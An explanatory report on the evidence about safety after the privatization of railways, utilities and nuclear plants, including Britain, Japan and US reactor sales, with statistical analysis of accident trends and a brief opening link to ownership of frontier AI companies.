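# Safety after privatization: evidence from railways, utilities and nuclear plants, and what it implies for frontier AI

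## What changes when a railway, utility or reactor is privatized

Privatization is the transfer of a business or its assets from the state to private owners. Since the 1980s governments in many countries have privatized railways, waterworks, gas networks and power companies, and the buyers have taken over equipment that can kill people when it fails. Economists have given good reasons to expect safety to improve, and good reasons to expect it to worsen, when a hazardous business passes to owners who seek profit. The reverse question arises for frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, because most are already private and some people propose moving them into public ownership.

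Governments rarely sold these businesses to make them safer. In the OECD's *Safety and Regulatory Reform of Railways* (2010), Andrew Evans of Imperial College London writes that the main aim of railway reform was better economic performance. According to Pollitt and Smith's *The Restructuring and Privatisation of British Rail* (2001), the British government's 1992 plan for its railways promised better service, more efficiency and value for money. Any change in safety was a side effect, and it usually had other possible causes besides the sale.

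### Four changes that often come together

Pollitt and Smith point out that reforming a state enterprise can involve changing its owner, reorganizing it into new companies and introducing competition, and that none of these requires the others. Price and safety rules also affect safety. This section therefore distinguishes four changes: a new owner, the end of price regulation, the break-up of one organization into many, and a new safety regime.

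Privatization transfers ownership from the state to private investors through a sale of shares or plant. The sale of the American freight railway Conrail changed little else. The US government formed Conrail from the bankrupt Penn Central under a 1973 law and sold the shares to the public in 1987 for $1.65 billion (Savage 2003, *Deregulation and Safety*). Conrail kept running its own trains on its own track after the sale. Congress had already loosened the price rules in 1980, and federal track inspection dated from the 1970s.

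Price regulation ends when a public body stops setting or approving what a company may charge. Most of America's freight railways had always been private, so they went through this change without being sold. A federal commission had reviewed their prices since 1887. The Staggers Act of 1980 let them sign private contracts with customers, though the commission kept some powers over goods such as coal, for which rail had few competitors. The contrast is sharper in electricity, where a price-regulated utility charges rates that a regulator sets to cover its approved costs and a return on its investment. A merchant generator instead sells electricity in a competitive wholesale market, with no guarantee that the price will cover its costs.

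British Rail is the standard example of break-up. Until 1994 this state-owned operator ran the trains and looked after the track. By 1997 more than a hundred companies did its work. Railtrack owned the main-line track and signals. Twenty-five companies ran passenger trains, paid Railtrack for access and leased nearly all their rolling stock from three others. Seven firms inspected and repaired the infrastructure, and six more replaced worn track. The government did most of this splitting before it sold anything, by setting up shadow companies inside the public sector. It then found buyers for them.

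A new safety regime changes who writes the safety rules, who inspects, and what happens to a company that breaks the rules. In 1970 Congress gave the Federal Railroad Administration power over all areas of railway safety. The agency sorted track into six classes, each with its own speed limit, and hired inspectors who could penalize railways that did not comply. Governments that restructure their railways often strengthen oversight at about the same time, and Evans reports that they have generally put substantially more resources into safety regulation.

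This overlap makes the evidence hard to interpret, as the American freight railways show. The rate of collisions and derailments due to track defects rose by two-thirds between 1975 and 1978, then fell to a quarter of its peak. The railways credited deregulation, which had restored their finances and let them spend more on track. Federal safety officials replied that the railways now had the money to do what inspectors had been asking for. Savage found that track spending and government inspections moved together so closely from the early 1980s to the mid-1990s that it was hard to separate their effects statistically. Ownership played no part in the dispute because most of these companies had not changed ownership.

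Five cases supply much of the evidence on privatization and safety, and they combine the four changes differently.

| Case | New private owner | End of price regulation | Break-up | New safety regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British Rail, 1994–97 | Yes | No; new regulators for track charges and fares | Yes, into more than 100 companies | Yes, under the Health and Safety Executive |
| Japanese National Railways, 1987 | Yes, in stages; the state held the shares at first | No | Yes, mainly by region; track and passenger trains stayed together | No new body; the transport ministry kept the role |
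| US reactors, from the late 1990s | Rarely from public hands; nearly all sellers were private | Yes | Partly; power plants separated from power lines | No; same regulator, with extra financial checks |
| Argentine water, 1990s | Yes, mostly through long contracts to run the service | No | Mostly no | Varied from place to place |
| Water in England and Wales, 1989 | Yes | No; a new regulator capped prices | Little; ten regional businesses stayed whole | Yes, with separate bodies for drinking water and rivers |

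Only the American reactors lost price regulation. In the other four cases, a public authority still had a say in what the new owners could charge. Evidence about market prices therefore has to come from the reactors, and evidence about private ownership mostly from the other cases. British Rail's owner, structure and oversight all changed within a few years, so the Hatfield crash of 2000, in which a train derailed on a broken rail, is not enough on its own to establish which change was to blame.

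### Who sold the American reactors

Between 1999 and 2007, 48 of the 103 reactors then operating in the United States passed from price-regulated utilities to merchant generators, a change usually called divestiture. *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (Davis and Wolfram, 2011) lists the seller and buyer of each one. Companies that were already private sold 46 of them. The New York Power Authority, which belongs to the state of New York, sold the other two, Indian Point 3 and James A. FitzPatrick. The list names one seller per reactor, so this count leaves out minority co-owners.

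Entergy, a private company that already owned six nuclear plants, bought the two New York plants for $967 million. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal safety regulator for reactors, approved the transfer in November 2000. Its staff had considered whether the new licensees had the skill and money to run the plants and whether there would be funds to dismantle them (NRC 2000). Even this sale is an imperfect test of privatization combined with market pricing, because Entergy agreed to sell all of Indian Point 3's output back to the Authority through 2004, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *FERC approves Entergy's nuclear purchases from NYPA*. The plant therefore had a new owner for about four years before its output could go to other buyers.

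Some of the other reactors stayed within the same corporate group. Public Service Electric & Gas in New Jersey transferred three to PSEG Power, and Texas Utilities Electric transferred two to TXU Generation. The way those reactors earned money did change. The American record is therefore mainly a test of market pricing and involves very little privatization.

The reactors also came under fewer operators, whereas British Rail was split among many companies. By Davis and Wolfram's count, the average reactor shared its operator with fewer than three others before the sales and more than six by 2009. The new owners were often specialists in running reactors, so the results may not apply to an industry full of newcomers.

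### Two rival predictions

Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, explain why private owners might cut costs too far. No contract can specify everything that matters about a service, so a manager can lower quality without breaching the contract. Suppose that effort *e* put into cutting costs saves *c(e)* but lowers quality by *b(e)*. A private owner keeps the saving and ignores the loss of quality, so he chooses the effort that maximizes *c(e) − e*. The best level for society is lower, because it maximizes *c(e) − b(e) − e*. A public employee cuts less than a private owner, because he needs the government's approval and receives only part of the gain.

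Public employees also have less reason to think of improvements, so the model is not an argument against private ownership. Hart and colleagues conclude that private provision is generally cheaper and that its quality may be higher or lower. Their main application is prisons, where a contractor might save money by hiring less qualified guards. The same problem arises in maintenance, because a contract can specify how often someone inspects a rail but can hardly specify how attentively. Hart and colleagues also remark that any regulatory policy can count as an incomplete contract, which extends the argument to regulated companies such as Railtrack. They treat the right to run a facility for a fixed term like ownership of it, so the argument also covers the Argentine water contracts.

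The rival prediction is that safety improves, because stoppages are so expensive for the owner. Davis and Wolfram give the example of a plant with two reactors and 2,000 megawatts of capacity, selling power at $60 per megawatt-hour. Each hour of running brings in $120,000, of which fuel takes about $14,000, and most other costs stay the same whether the plant runs or not. A day's stoppage therefore costs a merchant generator roughly $2.5 million in profit. A price-regulated utility in the same position runs its more expensive plants instead, and the regulator adjusts customers' rates to cover the difference. In an article for a London School of Economics blog, Hausman (2014) argues that merchant owners therefore have a strong incentive to avoid safety incidents that cause long shutdowns, and that this may have led them to improve management and maintenance.

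Hausman attaches demanding conditions to the argument. The argument relies heavily on a safety regulator that can close a plant it considers unsafe. It may fail at a plant near the end of its life, where the owner has little future profit to protect and may skip repairs. Limited liability weakens it further, because the owner would not pay the full cost of a catastrophe and so has too little reason to prevent one.

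Before the first reactor sale, the NRC asked for comments on its plans for deregulation. Its *Final Policy Statement on the Restructuring and Economic Deregulation* (1997) summarizes the 32 it received. Public-interest groups warned that owners would cut corners and defer investment. Many other commenters expected owners to do more preventive maintenance, because keeping a reactor available to run is more valuable in a competitive market. The NRC judged its existing rules generally sufficient, but it said that owners without regulated rates would have to prove that they could pay for safe operation and for dismantling the plant.

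Some of those commenters also asked the NRC to require every refuelling outage to last at least 250 hours and to oppose maintenance on a running reactor. Their request exposes a weakness in the argument from stoppages. An owner who loses income whenever the plant is shut down has a reason to prevent breakdowns, but also a reason to rush planned outages, when much inspection and repair takes place.

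The effect of privatization on safety seems to depend largely on which equipment an owner might neglect. A faulty turbine stops the plant and costs the owner money the same day, so the owner has a financial reason to maintain it, which also serves safety. An emergency pump sits idle in normal running and can decay at no cost to the owner until an inspector finds the fault or the pump is needed in an accident. Hart and colleagues' worry that private owners will cut costs at the expense of quality applies to equipment like the pump, unless the regulator is monitoring it.

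The NRC's *Effects of Deregulation on Safety*, a 2001 study of American airlines and railways and British nuclear power, concluded that an industry could stay acceptably safe after deregulation, especially where safety measures also raise productivity. It also found harm in all three industries, some of it caused by financial pressure and job cuts. Hausman's *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014) found that safety improved after American reactors were sold. In *Market deregulation and nuclear safety* (2019), Lei and Tsai found a much smaller effect after correcting what they considered errors in data and method.

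### Five risks for a restructured railway

Spending is only one of the ways in which a change of ownership could make an industry more dangerous. Evans names five risks in the OECD report:

- Unclear responsibilities: when separate organizations run the track and the trains, nobody may have defined or coordinated their new safety duties.
- Lost information: a warning that once travelled within one organization may weaken on its way across a company boundary.
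- Inexperienced entrants: companies with little practice in running a safe railway may join the industry.
- Changed working practices: staff may have to work in new ways. The NRC's 2001 study gives greater use of contractors as one instance that caused trouble.
- Lower safety spending: private operators may spend less on safety than public ones did in order to raise their profit.

Savage explains why inexperience could be a lasting problem. A new company pays for equipment and training immediately, but the benefit is avoiding crashes that would have occurred at random over many years. The company may know exactly what safety costs but have little idea what a crash would cost. Evans cautions that established operators might call newcomers unsafe simply to protect their own markets.

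Of the five, only lower safety spending follows directly from the pursuit of profit. Unclear responsibilities and lost information come from breaking up an organization, so they can also affect a state-owned railway. Britain faced both risks from 1994, when the government transferred the track from British Rail to Railtrack, two years before it sold Railtrack to private investors.

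## Choosing what to count as safety

Testing whether these risks came true after a sale requires a measure of safety. The OECD report lists measures ranging from passenger deaths to broken wheels and completed safety audits. They fall roughly into five groups: deaths and injuries, accidents, precursor events, the condition of equipment, and indicators of how well managers look after safety. A precursor event is a minor failure that does little harm but could have led to a serious accident, such as a train passing a red signal. Deaths matter most, but there are few that a railway or reactor owner could have prevented. Minor failures are much more common, though the number recorded depends heavily on who does the recording.

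### Whose deaths

A death is hard to overlook and means much the same thing everywhere, so deaths are usually the most reliable count. Most people who die on railways, however, are not killed in train crashes. According to Eurostat's *Railway safety statistics in the EU* (2025), 750 people died in railway accidents in the European Union in 2024. Of these, 492 were on the tracks without permission, 191 were using level crossings and only 16 were passengers. Better track maintenance does little to protect trespassers, so a new owner could let derailments become more frequent while better fences and crossing barriers reduced total deaths.

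Which railway looks safest also depends on which victims are counted. *The economics of railway safety* (Evans, 2013) gives the rates below. The rows overlap because deaths in collisions include passengers and staff.

| Deaths per billion train-kilometres | United States, 2000–09 | European Union, 2006–09 | Great Britain, 2000–09 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passengers and staff | 27.8 | 25.5 | 26.1 |
| In train collisions and derailments | 10.6 | 6.1 | 4.4 |
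| Trespassers | 397.6 | 215.6 | 85.8 |
| At level crossings | 291.1 | 103.2 | 20.2 |
| All accidental deaths | 725.4 | 353.1 | 137.8 |

American railways look five times as dangerous as British ones when measured by total accidental deaths, but the two are almost level when only deaths of passengers and staff are counted. Part of the gap in total deaths comes from geography, since the United States has nearly three times as many level crossings per kilometre of route.

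Even a count of deaths depends on how officials classify them. In the 1990s the British authorities recorded a death on the track as suicide only if a coroner had reached that verdict. They reported about 260 trespasser and suicide deaths a year, and classified 49% of them as trespassers. In the 2000s the industry's safety body began to classify suspected suicides as suicides too. The total hardly changed, but the trespassers' share dropped to about 18%, so recorded trespasser deaths fell from roughly 127 a year to 45 just after the government had sold British Rail. An analyst who missed the change in classification could credit privatization with saving about 80 lives a year.

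Counting only passengers avoids that problem, but then a single crash can dominate the figures. In 2023, 54 passengers died on EU railways, 49 of them in one crash in Greece. Britain's official method for checking railway safety allows for such outliers, as *Common Safety Indicators* (2026), from the rail regulator, the Office of Rail and Road, explains. When a five-year average runs more than 20% over its limit, statisticians look for the worst accident in the period. If it was worse than any in the years used to set the limit, they leave it out and recalculate the average. This is a sensible way to spot a gradual decline in safety, but a poor way to check whether a new owner has made disasters more likely.

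### Rates and recording rules

Counting accidents instead of deaths reduces the effect of luck, because the same derailment might kill nobody or fifty people. But a railway that runs twice as many trains will have more accidents even if each train is as safe as before. Analysts therefore divide the number of accidents by the amount of activity, often measured in train-kilometres for railways and reactor-years (one reactor operating for one year) for nuclear plants.

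Whether a railway meets a safety limit can depend on the denominator. The Office of Rail and Road calculated harm to British passengers from 2020 to 2024, counting a serious injury as a tenth of a death. The average was 2.24 per billion kilometres run by passenger trains, within the limit of 2.73, but 0.033 per billion kilometres travelled by passengers, over the limit of 0.028. Meeting either limit is enough under the rules, so the official verdict was "acceptable". The pandemic probably explains part of the difference, since trains kept running with few people on board.

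Rates per train-kilometre are useful for judging how well a company looks after its track and trains, while a traveller who wants to know the risk of a journey should ask for the rate per passenger-kilometre. Rates per reactor-year can mislead, because a merchant generator that runs its plant for more of the year could have more upsets per reactor-year even if each day of operation is as safe as before.

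Dividing accident counts by distance travelled, or by any other measure, does not correct for differences in what gets recorded. In the OECD report's figures for the early 2000s, recorded train accidents per 100 million train-kilometres ranged from 1.3 on Japan's main railways to 701 in Canada. Most of this roughly 500-fold gap reflects recording rules, which differ on whether to include accidents in freight yards, for example, and on how much damage makes an accident reportable. Rules also change over time. Until 2010, Eurostat notes, Belgium, Poland and Slovakia generally reported all railway accidents, while other EU countries reported only significant ones. When the three adopted the common definition, some of their counts fell for that reason alone.

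The better approach is to follow one country for many years under unchanged counting rules. In the OECD report, only the United States, Japan and Great Britain had records that allowed this. Australia and Canada had also privatized railways, but their definitions had changed too often or their records did not go back far enough. The railway evidence therefore comes from countries with good records, which may not be typical.

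### Signs of trouble before an accident

Precursor events are common enough to show a trend within a few years, so studies of American reactors often use initiating events, such as unplanned shutdowns. But the counts depend on people reporting the events. Elvik (2006), in *Economic deregulation and transport safety*, warned that many reported incidents need not mean low safety. They could equally mean that a company takes safety seriously, in which case one would expect it to have fewer accidents.

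Privatization can increase or decrease reporting. A contractor worried about losing its contract may keep quiet about a mistake that a state employee would have reported. A new regulator may demand reports that nobody used to file. Either would change the number of reports even if the danger stayed the same. The OECD report used only accident data for this reason.

American regulators reduce the problem by weighing events as well as counting them. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* describes how staff calculate the likelihood that each event would have ended in damage to the reactor core. Plants filed 165 event reports in 2024. Staff set 141 aside and analysed the other 24 as potential precursors, according to Hunter (2025), *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*. Weighing keeps twenty trivial reports from counting for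 more than one near-disaster, but it cannot correct for events that plants fail to report.

The condition of equipment can give an even earlier warning. Broken rails, for example, can reveal neglected track before a train derails. Counting safety devices is less informative. In 2009 automatic train protection, which brakes a train that is going too fast for the signals or the track, covered 4.2% of British track, compared with 92.4% in Italy and 99% in the Netherlands. Yet Britain had a lower death rate in collisions and derailments than the EU as a whole. It had installed a simpler braking system across its network by 2003, and Evans found that automatic train protection would not have prevented any of the fatal accidents between then and early 2012.

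Management indicators, such as the share of planned safety audits a company completes and assessments of its safety culture, help show whether managers are trying. But a company can complete every audit and fix little of what the auditors find. In regulators' overall ratings, almost everyone gets top marks. Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report* lists 90 of 95 American reactors in the highest category and the other five in the second. Such ratings may identify a bad plant, but they cannot show whether a good one has become slightly worse under a new owner.

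### How little a clean record proves

The usual count of the worst accidents is zero. In the 2025 fiscal year, no event at an American nuclear power plant met the NRC's criteria for an "abnormal occurrence", its term for events it considers significant for public health or safety. A run of such years is weak evidence that the owners are running their plants safely, as a short calculation shows.

If core damage happens at random, at the same yearly rate *r* at every reactor, the probability of seeing none in *N* reactor-years is *e*^(−*rN*). The 95% upper limit on *r* is the rate at which that probability falls to 5%. Setting *e*^(−*rN*) = 0.05 gives *rN* = ln 20 ≈ 3, so the limit is about 3/*N*.

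Merchant generators took over 48 reactors. If, for illustration, each ran for 15 years without core damage, the record would cover 720 reactor-years. At 95% confidence, that record would be compatible with a yearly risk of core damage as high as 3/720, or one in 240, per reactor.

The regulator aims for a far lower rate. The NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025) says the commissioners left a core-damage figure out of their 1986 safety goals. In 1990 they adopted less than one in 10,000 per year of reactor operation as a "very useful subsidiary benchmark" for judging rules on accident prevention, but told staff not to impose it as a requirement. The upper limit from the clean record is about 42 times that benchmark.

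| True yearly risk of core damage per reactor | Expected events in 720 reactor-years | Chance of a clean record |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.07 | 93% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.72 | 49% |
| 1 in 240 | 3.0 | 5% |

If new owners had made their reactors ten times as dangerous as the benchmark, there would still be an even chance of observing no core damage. The 48 reactors would have to run for 625 years without core damage to bring the upper limit on each reactor's annual risk down to one in 10,000.

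Engineers can estimate a plant's risk from a model instead of waiting for accidents. In 1987, the NRC's advisory committee on reactor safety cautioned that such methods dealt mainly with the design of a plant's systems and left out how well people operated it. A sale changes who operates the plant but not its design, so such a model could miss the sale's effect on safety.

Railways have more accidents to study, but few of the relevant kind. Evans identified 224 fatal collisions and derailments in the EU, Norway and Switzerland between 1990 and 2010. Of the 167 whose cause he knew, 23 resulted from failures of track, points or other infrastructure. That is about one a year across more than two dozen countries. A single country might have to wait decades to learn from fatal accidents alone whether a new owner was neglecting the rails.

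### What the reviews of the evidence found

There are two systematic reviews of the evidence. In one, Elvik found 25 studies that estimated the effect of transport deregulation on safety, and used meta-analysis to pool their results. Eleven dealt with roads, ten with aviation, two with traffic moving from one kind of transport to another, and only two with railways. Eighteen came from the United States. All of them used official records of fatal or injury accidents, so unreported incidents are hardly a problem. Elvik found no effect in aviation and no statistically significant effect on the roads. Railway deregulation was associated with better safety, but he declined to conclude from two observational studies that it was the cause.

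In *Profits before people*, Egan, Petticrew, Ogilvie and colleagues (2007) searched for experimental and quasi-experimental studies, in any language and from any OECD country since 1945, that compared health or injuries with and without privatization. From 13,532 records they identified 11 usable studies, ten from Britain and one from Portugal. One was about railways and three were about buses. They found no robust evidence that privatization raised injury rates among workers or customers. The strongest study did find more stress-related illness among employees after a privatization that came with job cuts.

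This is less reassuring than it sounds. Eleven studies of industries as different as cement and buses could easily miss a real effect. The reviews also overlap on railways, where it matters most here, because the one railway study in Egan's review was an early version of the British study that Elvik used. Evans wrote that study and the OECD report. Assessors have also disagreed about the quality of Egan's review, *Profits before people*. A 2009 appraisal in the journal *Clinical Governance* called it well conducted, while *Going upstream*, a 2019 review of reviews, rated it low quality.

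Beck and Watterson (2022), in *Privatization and Multi-Fatality Disasters*, rejected its conclusion. They counted British disasters that killed at least ten people and compared 1979–97, when Conservative governments privatized on a large scale, with the years before and after. Disasters rose from 1.11 to 1.42 a year, an increase that chance could easily explain (*p* = 0.624). But deaths in these disasters, excluding air crashes, rose from 31.4 to 40.1 a year, a statistically highly significant increase.

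The second result is weak. Their test treats each death as a separate event, although one explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988 killed 167 people. Without Piper Alpha, the average for 1979–97 falls to 31.4, the same as in the earlier period. The platform's operator was a private company that no government had privatized, and Beck and Watterson acknowledge the same of the period's maritime disasters. The dates also weaken the result, because the state still owned British Rail when 35 people died in the Clapham Junction rail crash of 1988. Britain had four such disasters from 1998 to 2007, after the big sales were complete.

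No newer systematic review of safety in privatized railways or utilities seems to have appeared. Recent reviews of ownership concentrate on health care. *The relationship between healthcare provider ownership and performance in high-income countries*, accepted for publication in November 2025, covers 31 systematic reviews. In 2024 researchers at the University of Oxford reviewed 13 studies that followed health services over time and found that more privatization generally went with worse care. Hospitals that converted to private ownership raised their profits in large part through staffing and the choice of patients, neither of which has a close counterpart in railway maintenance.

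## Estimating what would have happened without privatization: British and Japanese railways

A railway's accident record after a sale is hard to judge without a counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened had the state kept the railway. British and Japanese trains had been getting safer for many years under state ownership, so anyone who compared only the years before and after would credit the new owners with progress already under way. Andrew Evans instead asked whether the private railways did better or worse than the old trend. His studies of Britain and Japan are the only two statistical evaluations of a railway privatization in the OECD report.

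### Extending the old trend

Evans starts with a formula for the average number of accidents to expect in year *t*:

*λₜ = α kₜ e^(βt)*

Here *kₜ* is the number of train-kilometres run that year, *α* sets the general level of risk, and *β* is the yearly rate of change in accidents per train-kilometre. If *β* is −0.05, the accident rate falls by about 5% a year and halves roughly every 14 years. According to the OECD report, the passage of time stands in for many improvements in technology and management, which the formula does not model separately.

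He estimates *α* and *β* from the years before privatization only. He uses Poisson regression, which assumes that accidents happen at random around the average and finds the values that best fit the recorded counts. He then extends the curve into the private years, using the railway's actual traffic, and adds up the yearly figures to get the number of accidents expected if the old trend had continued. To get expected deaths, he multiplies this total by the average number of deaths per accident under the old owner.

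The last step is to subtract the expected number of accidents from the actual number and ask whether chance could explain the difference. The number of accidents varies from decade to decade even when nothing has changed, and the old trend is only an estimate. The standard error of the difference accounts for both sources of uncertainty. A difference of at least about twice its standard error is statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

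### Britain after British Rail

Evans (2007), in *Rail safety and rail privatisation in Britain*, applied the method to official records from 1967 to 2003. The OECD report gives his main results:

| Great Britain | Yearly trend before | Expected after | Actual after | Difference (standard error) | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fatal train collisions, derailments and overruns | −5.0% | 10.8 | 9 | −1.8 (5.0) | No |
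| Deaths in those accidents | | 39.6 | 59 | +19.4 (28.9) | No |
| Fatal collisions between trains and road vehicles | −1.5% | 43.5 | 28 | −15.5 (11.4) | No |
| Fatal personal accidents | −3.6% | 319 | 209 | −110 (26) | Yes |
| Significant train accidents, mostly non-fatal | −4.3% | 1,146 | 915 | −231 (55) | Yes |

The first three rows cover the ten years 1994–2003, and the last two cover the nine financial years from 1994/95 to 2002/03. An overrun occurs when a train fails to stop at the buffers. Personal accidents include a train striking someone on the track and a passenger falling from a train. Evans excluded trespassers.

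Every kind of accident was less frequent than British Rail's trend would have predicted. For personal accidents and significant train accidents, the gap is more than four standard errors, so chance is unlikely to explain it. Evans did not credit privatization with the improvement, since something else might have caused it. The count of significant train accidents also includes accidents on metros, which were not part of British Rail.

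The result for fatal train accidents is much weaker than it looks. With a standard error of 5.0, the number would have had to reach about 21, nearly twice what Evans expected, to count as a significant increase. A decrease would have been significant only if the decade had passed without a single fatal accident. The figures are therefore consistent with a real increase of up to about eight fatal accidents in ten years. The test for significant train accidents is far more sensitive and would have detected a rise of about 10%.

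Evans's comparison is a reasonable test of the whole reform but a weaker test of private ownership of the track, because it counts the private era from 1994 and investors did not own Railtrack until May 1996. Four of the nine fatal accidents happened before then and killed nine people in total. The other five killed 50.

### Ladbroke Grove and the excess of deaths

The private railway did worse than expected on only one measure, deaths in train accidents, and a single collision accounts for the excess. On 5 October 1999 a Thames Trains commuter train passed a red signal at Ladbroke Grove in west London and hit a high-speed train almost head-on. Of the 59 people killed in train accidents over the ten years, 31 died in this crash and 28 in eight others.

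Leaving out only Ladbroke Grove would bias the comparison in favour of the private railway, because British Rail's average includes two disasters of the same kind. A derailment at Hither Green killed 49 people in 1967, and the Clapham Junction collision killed 35 in 1988. If all three are removed, the expected number of deaths falls from 39.6 to about 27, almost the same as the actual 28.

Under British Rail, 2 of the 71 fatal accidents between 1967 and 1993 killed more than 30 people. If that share stayed the same after privatization, the probability that nine fatal accidents would include at least one on this scale is 1 − (69/71)⁹, or about 23%. One such disaster is therefore weak evidence against privatization. The calculation is also a weak defence of privatization, because ten years is too short to show whether disasters on this scale had become more likely.

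Evans had finished the analysis in *Fatal train accidents on Britain's mainline railways* (2000), but not yet published it, when the trains collided at Ladbroke Grove. He left the main text unchanged so that hindsight would not influence it, and added a postscript that raised his estimate of future deaths. The revised average was still just under four deaths a year, so Ladbroke Grove killed about as many people as he would have expected in eight years.

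Lord Cullen's public inquiry dealt with decisions from both before and after privatization. According to the trade magazine Railway Gazette, the root cause appears to have been an unsafe layout of track and signals that British Rail adopted when it rebuilt the approaches to Paddington station between 1989 and 1992. The inquiry confirmed that the immediate cause was the driver's passing the red signal, and it criticized the training Thames Trains gave him after hiring him in February 1999. The company had also decided in 1998 not to fit its trains with automatic train protection, which would have prevented the crash, according to Evans's records. The OECD report notes that the inquiry heard arguments both for and against changing the safety bodies set up at privatization.

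Evans saw no specific link between privatization and the number of people killed, partly because British Rail would have run the same types of train. That seems a fair argument about the severity of the collision, but neither it nor a trend line can show whether British Rail would have trained the driver better. The journalist Christian Wolmar has argued from the details of the Ladbroke Grove and Hatfield crashes that neither would have happened under British Rail. Evans considers this claim plausible but impossible to prove.

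### Japan after 1987

For Japan, Evans had yearly figures from 1971 to 2006, covering 16 years of the state-owned Japanese National Railways and 20 years of the regional JR companies that replaced it. He counted collisions, derailments and train fires, whether or not anyone was hurt. That gave him 806 accidents before privatization and 331 afterwards, far more than the 80 fatal train accidents in his British study.

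The accident rate fell by 5.0% a year before 1987, with a standard error of 0.8 percentage points. In most later years it was somewhat below the level predicted by extending that trend. Given each year's traffic, the earlier trend predicts about 455 accidents in 1987–2006, compared with the 331 that happened. However, a small error in the trend grows large over twenty years. If the true decline before 1987 was two standard errors steeper, at 6.6% a year, the expected number drops to about 350 and most of the gap disappears.

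Evans therefore tested the change more formally, by fitting four versions of his formula to all 36 years and measuring how badly each one missed the data:

| Version of the formula | Misfit (scaled deviance) | Improvement on the row above |
|---|---|---|
| No trend at all | 527.2 | |
| One steady trend throughout | 50.9 | 476.3 |
| One trend, with a sudden step at privatization | 48.4 | 2.5 |
| Separate trends before and after | 46.8 | 1.6 |

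An improvement in the model's fit has to exceed 3.84 to be statistically significant. Adding a trend improves the fit greatly, but allowing for privatization barely improves it. The best estimate of the sudden change at privatization is an 18% drop in accidents, with a standard error of 10 percentage points. Evans concluded that nobody should claim that the sale improved safety, but that the figures are evidence against it having increased accidents.

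He also checked whether the growth of bullet-train traffic had distorted the accident trend. The high-speed Shinkansen lines grew from 5% of train-kilometres in 1971 to 18% in 2006, and he assumed that they had only one accident in that period, a 2004 derailment that was caused by an earthquake and hurt nobody. More traffic on such safe lines would lower the average accident rate even if the ordinary lines became no safer. When he excluded the Shinkansen, the estimated yearly decline in the accident rate before privatization was 4.5% instead of 5.0%, and his conclusion stayed the same.

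### The Amagasaki derailment

The Japanese count includes a harmless derailment and a catastrophe as one accident each. It records nine accidents in the 2005 fiscal year, a low number by past standards, but one of them was the worst Japanese railway accident since privatization. On 25 April 2005, a JR West commuter train entered a curve near Amagasaki at about 116 km/h, where the limit was 70 km/h, and two of its cars hit an apartment building. UIC's *Japan* (2013), a notice from the international railway association, reports that 106 passengers and the driver were killed and 562 people were injured. The crash killed nearly twice as many people as all of Britain's fatal train accidents from 1994 to 2003 combined.

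Evans did not analyse deaths because the Japanese figures counted trespassers together with passengers and staff. His result therefore concerns how often Japanese trains had accidents, not how many people the accidents killed. Disasters also happened under state ownership. In 1963 a three-train crash at Tsurumi killed 161 people, according to a news report reposted by BLET, an American train drivers' union.

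The investigators' account of Amagasaki does point to how the private company managed its staff. *Invisible Mutuality between Structural Inertia and Learning Disability* (Atsuji, Nguyen and Ueda, 2013) reconstructs the last minutes from the official report. The train had overrun the previous stop by about 72 metres and left 90 seconds late. The driver asked the conductor to report a shorter overrun, and the conductor told the control room it had been eight metres. While the dispatcher questioned this over the radio, the driver listened and took notes, and he had not touched the controls for 40 seconds when the train derailed.

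The official report linked his behaviour to fear of *nikkin kyoiku*, JR West's retraining for staff who had made mistakes. He had been through it three times, for a total of 18 days. Employees spent whole days writing reports under supervision and could lose pay. Some had to copy out work rules or pull weeds. The Japan Times' *Driving a train under pressure* (2007) reports that the investigators' draft named excessive speed as the principal cause but also mentioned heavy pressure from the way the company managed its operations and staff.

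A later review went further, calling the derailment a typical organizational accident, in which problems at JR West induced the driver's error. The Japan Transport Safety Board, which had replaced the original investigating commission, appointed the review team after learning that the investigation had been compromised. According to The Japan Times' *Accident report leaked to JR West*, a member of the commission had given the draft report to the company's president and called for the removal of a clause unfavourable to JR West. Almost 16 years after the crash, JR West also described it as an organizational accident, in *朝向未來實現鐵路安全之路* (roughly, "The road to safe railways in the future"). The company asked why its timetable had left too little time to recover from delays and why its treatment of crews had come to be seen as punitive.

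It is harder to say how much of this came from privatization. Atsuji and colleagues blame a timetable crowded by competition with other private railways, a culture inherited from the state railway, and managers who put profit above safety. JR West rebuilt the line in 1996 with a curve about half the radius of the old one, and in 2005 the curve had no equipment to slow a speeding train automatically. Government policy contributed by allowing the JR companies to use an older system that could not stop a speeding train, while requiring the other major private railways to install a newer one.

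A comparison with JR East, created by the same privatization, suggests that individual companies' choices also mattered. Atsuji and colleagues report that JR East budgeted 25 billion yen for safety measures and JR West 3.5 billion. JR East's larger size explains part of this sevenfold gap, but probably not all of it.

### Where trend extrapolation can mislead

The method's weak point is its assumption that the old trend would have continued. Elvik found that most of the deregulation studies he reviewed assume this, and he thought it perhaps the most reasonable assumption available, as long as the old trend is described well. British Rail's trend was far from smooth. *Fatal Train Accidents on Britain's Main Line Railways* (Evans, 2020) reports 11.1 fatal train accidents per billion train-kilometres in 1967–71 and 4.7 in 1977–81, with the rate still at 4.7 ten years later.

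Changing the assumption shifts the expected number by a few accidents either way. If British Rail's progress had stopped at the end of 1993, the expected number for the next ten years would have been about 14 instead of 10.8. If progress had sped up to the European Union's rate, it would have been about 10. Fatal collisions and derailments per train-kilometre fell by 6.3% a year across the EU between 1990 and 2009 (Evans 2013). The private railway had nine, which is below all three figures, but none of the differences is statistically significant. Uncertainty about the old trend makes a bigger difference. Moving the 5.0% decline by one standard error (1.6 points) in either direction gives an expected number from about 8 to about 15.

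The formula assumes that accidents rise in proportion to train-kilometres, which grew by more than a fifth in Britain between 1992–96 and 2002–06. But collisions might rise faster than traffic, because trains on a crowded line get in each other's way more often. In that case, the private railway did better than the comparison suggests. Personal accidents may depend more on the number of passengers than on the number of trains.

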